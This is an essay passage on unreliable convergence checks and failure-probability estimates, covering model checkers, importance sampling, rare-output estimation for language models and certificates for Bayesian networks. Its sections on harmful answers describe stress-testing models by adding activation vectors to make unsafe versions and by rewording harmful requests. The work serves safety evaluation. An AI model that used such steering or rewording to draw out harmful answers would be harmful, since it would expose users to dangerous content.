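Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its current state at each step. When it leaves, it fails half the time and shuts down safely otherwise. It will leave eventually, so its probability of failure is 0.5.

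With a tolerance of one in a million on the absolute change, value iteration stops after one round, because the value has risen only from 0 to 0.0000005. The program reports that number, which is a millionth of the true value, 0.5. With the same tolerance on the relative change, the program runs for about 693,000 rounds and reports 0.25, which is half the true value.

Each round closes only a millionth of the gap between the current value and the answer, so the remaining error is about a million times the last change. If the program had that multiplier, it could stop safely. In planning problems that discount future costs, the discount supplies one. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, the remaining error is at most nine times the last change. But discounting a failure probability would make late failures count for less, and *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier,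 Klein and colleagues, points out that this makes little sense here.

### Haddad and Monmege's counterexample

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example in which the delay comes from the whole system, rather than from a single state that keeps returning to itself, which simple algebra could remove. The system has 21 states in a row, with the target at one end and a dead end at the other, and starts in the middle. From any state between the middle and an end, it is equally likely to move one place further out or return to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches the target with probability 0.5.

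They ran PRISM, a widely used model checker, with a tolerance of 0.001. It stopped after 10 rounds with a result of 0.000977 under the absolute rule, and after 780 rounds with a result of 0.198 under the relative rule. Both times PRISM reported that value iteration had converged and gave no warning. On a version with 41 states, Baier and colleagues got 0.1943 from PRISM and 0 from another model checker, MRMC.

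These examples are artificial, and value iteration meets its tolerance on most published case studies, but Baier and colleagues also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks. The output looks the same whether the stopping rule worked or failed, so a good record on other models does not help a user tell whether it worked on a new one.

### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's solution, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice. One run rises from 0. The other falls, starting from 1 everywhere except in states that can never reach failure. The answer always lies between the two runs, and the algorithm stops when they are close enough. This gives a two-sided bound, like the one bidirectional Monte Carlo gives for a normalising constant, but it holds with certainty instead of high probability. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*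 (2024), two groups discovered this stopping rule independently.

On the 21-state example, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds and returned an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. In the system that rarely moves, the gap between the two runs after n rounds is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, so narrowing it to one millionth takes about 13.8 million rounds.

Haddad and Monmege also proved a limit on the number of rounds. Let η be the smallest nonzero transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which the system has some chance of finishing, whatever its state and policy. The chance of finishing within I steps is then at least η^I, and for a tolerance ε the algorithm stops within

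I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

rounds. For the 21-state example this gives about 70,700, nearly seven times the number it needed. A tool could run plain value iteration for that many rounds and be safe, but the limit grows exponentially with I. Interval iteration can stop as soon as the two runs meet.

### End components

The upper run can get stuck. Suppose a controller can switch a machine between two idle modes indefinitely, or restart it from the second mode. A restart causes a failure half the time and a safe shutdown otherwise, so the maximum probability of failure is 0.5.

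The upper run starts both idle modes at a value of 1. The first mode leads only to the second, so its value stays at 1. The second mode's value is the larger of 0.5, for restarting, and 1, for returning to the first mode, so it also stays at 1. Because each mode's value keeps the other's at 1, the interval never gets narrower than 0.5 to 1.

The two modes form an end component, a set of states that some policy can keep the system in forever. To compute a maximum probability, the program first merges each end component into one state and keeps only the actions that can leave it. In the example, this leaves restarting as the only action, and both runs give 0.5. If an end component has no way out, failure is impossible from there, so the program sets its value to 0. For a minimum probability, the program can set the value to 0 for every end component that does not contain the failure state,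 because a policy can avoid failure by staying inside.

The program can find end components from the graph of possible transitions, without using the probabilities, but merging them changes the model and takes extra memory. Merging is harder still in stochastic games, where one player tries to cause the event and another tries to prevent it. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, explain that the sets to merge in these games depend on the values the algorithm is computing. Their algorithm groups states temporarily and revises the groups as its estimates improve.

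### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration is slow on systems that take a long time to finish. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gets tighter bounds by also tracking the probability that the outcome is still undecided.

For a Markov chain, let x(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s, and y(s) the probability of still being undecided after k steps. Let m be the undecided state most likely to fail, and p its failure probability. From m, the system either fails within k steps or is still undecided, in which case its chance of failing from then on is at most p. So p ≤ x(m) + y(m)·p, which gives p ≤ x(m)/(1 − y(m)). The largest value of x(s)/(1 − y(s)) over all undecided states is therefore an upper limit on the failure probability of any undecided state, and the smallest is a lower limit. The failure probability from the starting state s₀ lies between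 x(s₀) + y(s₀) × (lower limit) and x(s₀) + y(s₀) × (upper limit).

In the system that rarely moves, one round gives x = 0.0000005 and 1 − y = 0.000001. With only one undecided state, both limits are 0.5, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer.

Decision processes need more care because the best action can change as the limits tighten. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the formula alone would put the upper limit at 0.29 after two rounds, below the maximum probability of 0.5. Their algorithm instead sets the limit at 0.75, the lowest value for which the actions it has chosen so far are still the best.

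In tests on 130 combinations of model and property, with a tolerance of one in a million, sound value iteration needed fewer rounds than interval iteration in almost all cases and was about 20% faster on average. A variant that solves the model one strongly connected component at a time was about as fast as plain value iteration, which gives no guarantee about the error in its result. Like interval iteration, sound value iteration requires the model checker to deal with end components first.

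### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, took advantage of the fact that plain value iteration is usually right. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Run value iteration until the usual rule stops it.
2. Guess an upper bound by raising every value slightly, for example by one part in a million.
3. Update the guess. If no value goes up, the guess is a proven upper bound. If the guess fails, tighten the tolerance and return to step 1.

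The proof works because a larger input to the update never gives a smaller output. If one update does not raise the guess anywhere, further updates cannot either, and the true values must lie at or below the guess.

In the system that rarely moves, the first guess is 0.25 plus one part in a million. The update raises this guess, so the algorithm rejects it. The algorithm rejects about 20 guesses before one succeeds.

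| Method, with a tolerance of one in a million | Rounds | Result (exact answer 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute change | 1 | 0.0000005 |
| Value iteration, relative change | 693,000 | 0.25 |
| Interval iteration | 13.8 million | 0.4999995 to 0.5000005 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 13.9 million | 0.4999998, with proven bounds |

Optimistic value iteration performs worst on examples like this one. Hartmanns and Kaminski tested it on 94 benchmark problems, half about probabilities and half about expected costs or rewards, and found that it usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration. Where it took much longer, plain value iteration had often given a wrong answer. All three methods with proven bounds gave correct answers wherever a reference answer was available.

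For expected costs and rewards, optimistic value iteration was generally the fastest of the three. For probabilities, it was faster on all but six problems when every method worked on the same simplified model. There was no clear winner when each method did only the preparation it required, since optimistic value iteration can skip merging end components when it calculates probabilities. However, optimistic value iteration may never stop, because its guesses can keep failing verification, though this did not happen on any of the benchmarks.

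### Exact methods with inexact solvers

Two other kinds of algorithm, policy iteration and linear programming, are exact in theory. Policy iteration evaluates one policy at a time and improves it until no change helps. Linear programming turns the problem into a set of constraints. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues tested both on a harder version of Haddad and Monmege's example. Their version adds an action, available in almost every state, that jumps directly to either end of the row with equal probability. The best policy reaches the target with probability 2/3 and the worst with probability 1/3, but when the row is long, choosing well in any one state gives only a tiny advantage.

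With 20 steps from the middle to each end, plain value iteration in two model checkers, Storm and mcsta, gave 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum. Policy iteration was correct up to 20 steps but not beyond. Nine linear programming solvers failed at different lengths, and the most robust was correct up to 34 steps. Beyond 34 steps, policy iteration and all nine solvers gave the same wrong maximum of about 0.5, so trying a different algorithm would not have revealed the error.

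Tightening the tolerances of two of the best solvers from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ raised the longest row they could handle from 18 steps to 28, but every setting still failed at some length. Only exact arithmetic with fractions was reliable, and it took longer.

Hartmanns and colleagues also proved that policy iteration can give a final answer that is off by more than ε even when the solver that evaluates each policy is accurate to within ε. This happens because a small error can make the algorithm miss a much better action.

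### Rounding error

The proofs for interval iteration assume exact arithmetic, but practical tools use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, reports that mcsta ran value iteration in a 2020 competition until no value changed, and that in 9 of 44 problems the final number was still further from the true value than the tolerance allowed. The iteration stopped early because each further improvement was too small to change the rounded number.

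Rounding can also make the algorithms with proven bounds return wrong answers. Hartmanns used three tools to check whether the probability of an event was at most one half in a small model where it was 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, so the correct answer was no. Storm returned yes even when he requested a sound algorithm, and PRISM's interval iteration returned the correct answer only when the tolerance was not too strict. A difference of 10⁻¹⁸ rarely matters in itself, but a tool that offers a guarantee should not give a definite wrong answer.

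The remedy is to round every operation down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. The interval then always contains the answer, and if it includes one half, the tool can report that the question is undecided. Rounding outwards may keep the bounds further apart than the user asked for, in which case the tool returns the wider interval.

Hartmanns measured how much controlling the rounding direction slowed the tool on 31 problems. On a recent Intel laptop, switching the direction back and forth roughly doubled the running time. There was almost no slowdown with AVX-512, a set of processor instructions in which each operation specifies its own rounding direction. Java, C# and Python give programmers no control over rounding, so he wrote this part of the tool in C.

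### A machine-checked implementation

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set, and that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

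Interval iteration has been verified in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, from its mathematical definition down to low-level code with directed rounding. The main theorem states that the two numbers the code returns for each state are lower and upper bounds on the true probability. A separate proof shows that the bounds meet when the arithmetic is exact. There is no such proof for floating-point arithmetic, so the code might return a wide interval, but the interval will always contain the true probability.

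The researchers put this code into mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. The bounds came within one in a million of each other every time. The code was as fast as the unverified versions and used about 20% more memory than the standard one.

The theorem assumes that the code receives a well-formed model in which another program has already merged the end components. The parser, the merging step and the conversion of probabilities to floating-point numbers were unverified, so a mistake in any of them could still produce a proven bound on the wrong quantity.

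### Default settings

PRISM still uses plain value iteration for MDPs unless the user chooses something else. As of December 2026, its manual page *Solution methods and options* gives a default tolerance of one in a million on the relative change between iterations. The manual recommends interval iteration, which is optional, for avoiding premature convergence. Quatmann and Katoen reported in 2018 that Storm also used plain value iteration by default, and in Hartmanns's 2021 tests Storm still used a sound algorithm only on request.

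As a useful safeguard, PRISM by default stops with an error after 10,000 rounds instead of reporting a number. The system that rarely moves would trigger this error. If its chance of leaving were high enough for value iteration to finish within 10,000 rounds, the result would be within about 0.2% of the correct answer. But an obvious response to the error is to raise the limit. If the user raises it to a million and leaves the tolerance unchanged, value iteration will report 0.25.

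### Errors in the model

A proven bound applies only to the model. In PRISM's description, the user builds a precise mathematical model and the tool analyses properties against it. If an engineer leaves out the shared power supply of the two pumps, interval iteration will give tight and correct bounds on the model's probability, but that probability will differ from the real system's.

Small transition probabilities are a particular problem because they are hard to measure and can determine the answer. In the system that rarely moves, suppose the model gives a 0.5 in a million chance per step of moving to the failure state, but the real chance is 0.75 in a million. The true probability of failure is then 0.6. Interval iteration on the model still returns an interval one millionth wide around 0.5, so its error is about 0.1, or 100,000 times the interval's width.

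Engineers can include some of this uncertainty in the model. Haddad and Monmege extended interval iteration to models with a range for each transition probability. If the engineer knows only that the chances of failing and of shutting down safely are each between 0.25 and 1 in a million per step, the probability of eventual failure could be from 20% to 80%. Those bounds are much wider, but they are correct if the ranges contain the true probabilities and the model includes every important way to fail.

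## Failure rates estimated by sampling

A model checker requires the probability of every transition, which nobody can specify for a language model or a car in traffic. Testers instead run such systems many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero. Methods that make failures more common in the sample can miss half of the risk even when their estimated error is small.

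### No failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure, unless they can also rely on earlier evidence that the system is safe.

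A clean test record is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day would fail about 300 times a day. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

As in the pump example, the running average stays at exactly zero until the first failure, and so does the usual estimate of its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a rule that ends the test once the average has stayed the same for 1,000 trials would end it with an estimate of zero nine times out of ten. If the tester carries on and the first failure comes at trial 2,000, the estimate jumps from zero to five times the true value.

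### Sampling one failure region out of two

Importance sampling needs fewer trials if it draws from a distribution in which failures are common. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failures' importance weights divided by the number of draws.

If x has a standard normal distribution and a system fails when x is above 4 or below −4, the exact probability of failure is 0.0000633, split equally between the two sides. An engineer who knows only about failures above 4 might draw from a normal distribution centred at +4. Half of the draws are failures, and each has weight w(x) = e^(8 − 4x), which is at most 0.00034. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is about 0.0000317, with a standard error of 0.0000007. Plain sampling would need about 70 million draws to estimate the upper region that precisely.

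The estimate is half the true value, and the error is 47 times the reported standard error. This sampler produces a value below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because such a draw would have a weight of at least 26 billion. One such draw among the 10,000 would raise the estimated probability to more than 2 million. The true standard error, which accounts for such draws, is about 21, even though the probability being estimated cannot exceed 1.

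Drawing half of the sample around +4 and half around −4 solves the problem:

| 10,000 draws from | Typical estimate (per million) | Reported standard error (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| The real distribution | 0 | 0 |
| A normal centred at +4 | 31.7 | 0.7 |
| An equal mixture centred at +4 and −4 | 63.3 | 1.3 |

The correct estimate has the largest reported error of the three, so an engineer who chose the sampler with the smallest reported error would choose wrongly. Pareto k-hat, computed from the failure weights, would not reveal the problem either, because none of the observed weights is unusually large. The sample contains no evidence of what it missed, as happens when all Markov chains miss the same region.

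### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is often close to e^L, where L is the KL divergence KL(p‖q) of the target p from the sampling distribution q. For a rare event, p is the real distribution restricted to failures. They proved that with e^(L + t) draws, the average relative error is at most

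e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2),

where w is now the density of p divided by that of q, evaluated at a random real failure. With e^(L − t) draws, the estimate is likely to be far too low, provided log w rarely falls far below its average, L.

The number of draws is more a threshold than a guide to precision. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the first term shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of draws, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many draws.

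The rule works when log w is similar for most failures, which is far from true in the two-region example. For the sampler centred at +4, log w averages 0.8 for failures above 4 and 34.6 for failures below −4. The average over all failures is 17.7, so the rule implies that 47 million draws would be enough. However, the chance that 47 million draws include one below −4 is about 3 in 100 million. This does not contradict the theorem, because its second term is still above 1 at that sample size and therefore guarantees nothing.

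*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule of thumb with an exact condition. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error vanishes if and only if w/n tends to zero for a random real failure. Here half of all failures have a w of about 10^15, so n has to be much larger than that. But checking the condition requires knowing about the failures below −4.

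Chatterjee and Diaconis also criticised the common practice of stopping sampling once the estimated variance is small. In their example, they reweighted 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated the total probability, which is exactly 1. A typical draw has 50 heads and a weight of 0.00016, so the estimate depends on the few draws with many more heads. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a million draws, even when the actual error was large.

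Chatterjee and Diaconis then proved that for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size by which this test will declare convergence with probability at least 1 − 4ε, however hard the problem is. A valid test could not do this, because some problems need far more draws than others. The proof shows the flaw only in principle, because its upper limit on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1. It also doesn't cover the more commonly used rescaled versions of the variance, which they suspected have the same flaw.

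A sample size based on the true variance has the opposite problem of being too large. In the coin example, it is 2.8 million draws, while e^L is about 3,700.

As an alternative, they suggested measuring the largest weight's average share of the total and accepting the result if this is below, say, 1%. This test works well in the coin example, but they also gave a case where it fails because half of the target's probability sits on a single point that the sampler almost never draws. The two-region example is similar. The largest share among the failure weights is about 0.1%, well below 1%, so the test would accept the result.

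### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) extends this problem to language models under the name low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to see by random sampling. In the paper, the property is that a particular token, or word fragment, is the model's top choice for the next one. Such outputs matter even while they are rare, partly because a change in the inputs can make them much more common.

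"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method for estimating how often a model outputs a given rare token. The tests used small transformers with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and weights them by how likely they are. Activation extrapolation records the network's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the network would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

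The main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 recorded activations yield 100 million combinations. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but the method's preparatory step only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose one input in 1,000 produces a strong signal for the token, and a different one in 1,000 produces a remainder that would let that signal make the token the model's output. Recombination then gives a probability of one in a million. But if every input that produces the signal also produces a stronger signal for another token, the true probability is zero.

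Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that this method overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens. More seriously, the importance sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring had hidden this because it first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown risk cannot make that adjustment.

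Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It sets a series of thresholds, the last of which is the rare event itself, so that a fair share of the cases that pass one threshold also pass the next. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. Between stages, a Markov chain generates new activations from a distribution that is fitted to the recorded ones and treats their coordinates as independent. Some of the resulting estimates were far too low. The researchers traced these errors to the fitted distribution rather than to chains that had run too briefly, so running the chains for longer would not have helped.

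The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. The staged method was best or nearly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. A safety team might reasonably prefer it for that reason, though it isn't guaranteed to overestimate on another model. The reference values are also uncertain, because they come from 4.3 billion random inputs, among which a one-in-a-billion token appears about four times.

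### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Other researchers hold the query fixed and study how often a model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

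To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from that version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

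They also had another model reword each request without trying to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the probability of harm for another wording.

It is also unclear how far to trust an estimate of 5 in a trillion. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, and finding no harm in that many samples shows only that the probability is below about 0.03%. The comparison also left out requests whose samples contained no harm. Like the sampler centred at +4, the unsafe version may readily produce one kind of harmful answer but rarely produce another. Angell and colleagues also used a language model to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

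Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, chose events whose probability they could verify, such as a given token appearing somewhere in the next 50. The model computes a probability for that token at every step, so each ordinary run contributes to an accurate reference value even if the token never appears. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often and sampled from the copy. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. With training included, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

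They split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

Here r is the share of samples in which the event occurs, and χ² measures how unevenly the altered model covers the ways the event can occur. A tester can easily measure r. In the example with two failure regions, r is one half and the first term is 1. The second term is about 10^15, but a tester would estimate it at about 3.5 from a sample of 10,000. Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a small example where the sampler favours one side of the event, and they conclude that the observed weights cannot be used to certify that the sampler covers paths that never appeared. Their training penalizes the altered model for concentrating on a few paths, but the penalty cannot recover a path that is missing from the training signal.

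### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to "mechanistic" estimators, which calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes one for simple layered networks. The algorithm starts with a known distribution of inputs and computes summary statistics of the activations layer by layer. Tracking only each unit's mean and variance would treat the units as independent, as a mean-field approximation does. The algorithm can also track higher-order statistics, which capture more of the dependence between units but take more compute.

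On wide networks with random weights, the method is much more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and it can estimate low probabilities. Its guarantee covers the average error over random weights as the width grows without limit, and doesn't bound the error for any particular network. Ignoring the remaining dependence between units is also safest with random weights, because training creates such dependence. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

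### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

A developer who can measure the risk of individual queries still has to predict the worst of the many more that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test. For each query they measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

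ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a high threshold ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. Fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test gives an estimate of the score that one query in n should exceed.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's probability. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

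Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute.

| Forecast of the worst query | Extreme-value line | Log-normal fit to all the scores |
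|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average absolute error was below 0.02 for both methods, but the average error in powers of ten was 1.7, which is a factor of 50. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Larger tests improved accuracy, and 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

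A good fit to the ten highest scores shows that the line describes the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in 20,000 is of a different kind, perhaps in an unusual format, and produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, and the ten points can still lie exactly on a line. With the numbers above, the forecast for 90,000 queries would be about 1.5%, but those queries would almost certainly include at least one that has a 50% chance of producing the behaviour.

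The researchers had all 100,000 queries, so their experiments could have revealed a group like this one, but not one a thousand times rarer. A service handling billions of queries would often encounter such a group. Jones and colleagues say that their tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude and assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but attackers who adapt their queries to the model would violate that assumption at any scale.

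Angell and colleagues applied similar forecasts to their importance sampling estimates, and the predictions for unseen queries were accurate. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to fitting and the rest to testing. Almost every request therefore had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows how well the method forecasts for new wordings but not for new kinds of request.

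## Safety guarantees computed from an approximate posterior

Some safety guarantees are computed rigorously, but from an approximate posterior. The calculation can prove that a probability is at least 97%, or at most 1%, under that approximation, but the probability under the exact posterior may be very different. Researchers have computed such guarantees for Bayesian neural networks and have proposed using them to check an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them.

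### Probabilistic safety of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Training updates this distribution from a prior to a posterior. The network then predicts by averaging the predictions of networks whose weights are drawn from the posterior.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how likely such a draw is to behave safely across a whole region of inputs. Let T be the region, for instance every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic safety is

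P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f^w(x) is in S for every x in T ),

where f^w is the network with weights w, and the probability is over w. A single bad input in T is enough to make a weight setting unsafe.

The algorithm finds a lower bound on this probability:

1. Draw a weight setting from the fitted distribution.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary within a small interval.
3. Calculate a range that contains the output for every weight setting in the box and every input in T.
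4. Keep the box if the whole range lies inside S.
5. Repeat, merge boxes that overlap, and add up the probability that the remaining boxes contain.

Step 3 works through the network layer by layer. If a weight lies between −0.5 and 1 and its input lies between 1 and 2, their product is smallest and largest at endpoints of those ranges, so it lies between −1 and 2. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives a range for the neuron's total input. The usual activation functions are increasing, so applying them to both ends of that range gives a range for the neuron's output. The final range may be wider than necessary, but it includes every possible output, so every box that passes contains only safe weight settings. A version that propagates straight-line bounds instead of intervals gives tighter results but takes about five times as long.

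Wicker and colleagues tested a network with 512 hidden units that advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The interval method gave lower bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999 for four safety properties, in at most 136 seconds. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that classifies handwritten digits, the bound was above 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images.

Useful bounds are harder to obtain for larger networks because a box's probability is a product over all the weights. With 10,000 weights, a box that covers 99.9% of each weight's distribution contains only 0.005% of the total probability. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) shows that boxes of a fixed size can therefore give valid but minuscule bounds, and adjusts the box size to each problem.

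### Which distribution the bound describes

The algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability that weights drawn from q, the Gaussian fitted by variational inference, are safe. It adds up probability under q, and the proof assumes that the weights follow q. The definition of P_safe, however, conditions on the training data, which suggests the exact posterior.

In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Patane and colleagues added upper bounds and described their bounds as sound for the whole posterior. They use p(w|D), which normally denotes the exact posterior, for whatever distribution Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational inference has estimated. A reader who overlooks this could mistake the result for a two-sided bound under the exact posterior. In their 2020 paper, they had objected to a rival approach that replaces the network with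 a Gaussian process, because its guarantees would apply to the approximation and not to the actual network.

Certifying q is well justified if a developer deploys the fitted distribution and draws weights from it, because the certificate then describes exactly the system in use. PAC-Bayes certificates have a similar basis. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives limits on a fitted distribution's true error rate from its error on the data and its divergence from the prior. These limits hold even if the fit is far from the exact posterior, but they concern the average error on new data, not the worst input in a region. Neither kind of certificate gives the probability that the network is unsafe given the data.

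The earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.9 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the variables are the weights of a tiny network with output (w₁ + w₂)x, where x ranges from 0 to 1, and the network counts as safe if its output never exceeds 3. The probability that it is safe is 93.8% under the exact posterior and 99.99994% under the mean-field fit. With enough small boxes, the algorithm would certify nearly all of the mean-field probability, so the certified chance of unsafe behaviour would be about 110,000 times too low.

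A user who knew the total variation distance between q and the exact posterior could subtract it from the certificate. For example, a bound of 0.97 and a distance of 0.1 would give a bound of 0.87 that is valid under the exact posterior. The distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two distributions, but this limit is uninformative once KL reaches 2 nats. For a large network, nobody knows KL. Recent work still computes probabilities under the fitted distribution. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each layer's weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, and its high-probability limits on their size hold under the variational posterior.

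### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

For small networks, there are theorems about what the fitted distribution gets wrong. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They proved that under any mean-field Gaussian distribution over the weights, certain points r on the line between two inputs p and q satisfy

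Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).

This holds, for example, if the line passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than either p or q. For dropout, the variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at those inputs, as long as dropout is not applied to the inputs themselves.

This happens because the output weights are independent. Once the first layer is fixed, the output variance is a sum of one non-negative term per hidden unit, and each term is a convex function of the input. Correlations between weights could add negative terms, which would allow the variance to be small at two clusters of data and large between them. A factorised distribution has no such terms, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot help.

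Foong and colleagues confirmed that the exact posterior behaves differently from the mean-field and dropout approximations by training networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the exact solution for an infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. The mean-field fit and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

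This matters for a certificate if T lies in the gap. Suppose the standard deviation of the output under q is 0.1 at each cluster, so the theorem limits it to 0.14 in between. Suppose also that the exact posterior's standard deviation there is 1, and that a safe output must be within 0.5 of the mean. If the outputs are Gaussian, a given input in the gap is safe with probability 99.96% under q but 38% under the exact posterior. A certificate near 99.9% would be valid for q but badly misleading about what the data support.

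Foong and colleagues also proved that with two wide enough hidden layers, mean-field distributions can match any continuous mean and variance to any accuracy. But when they fitted deeper networks by maximising the ELBO, similar gaps in the uncertainty often remained. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of deep networks. In its example, a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units was clearly more uncertain between the clusters, although less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

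### Long-run sampling as a reference

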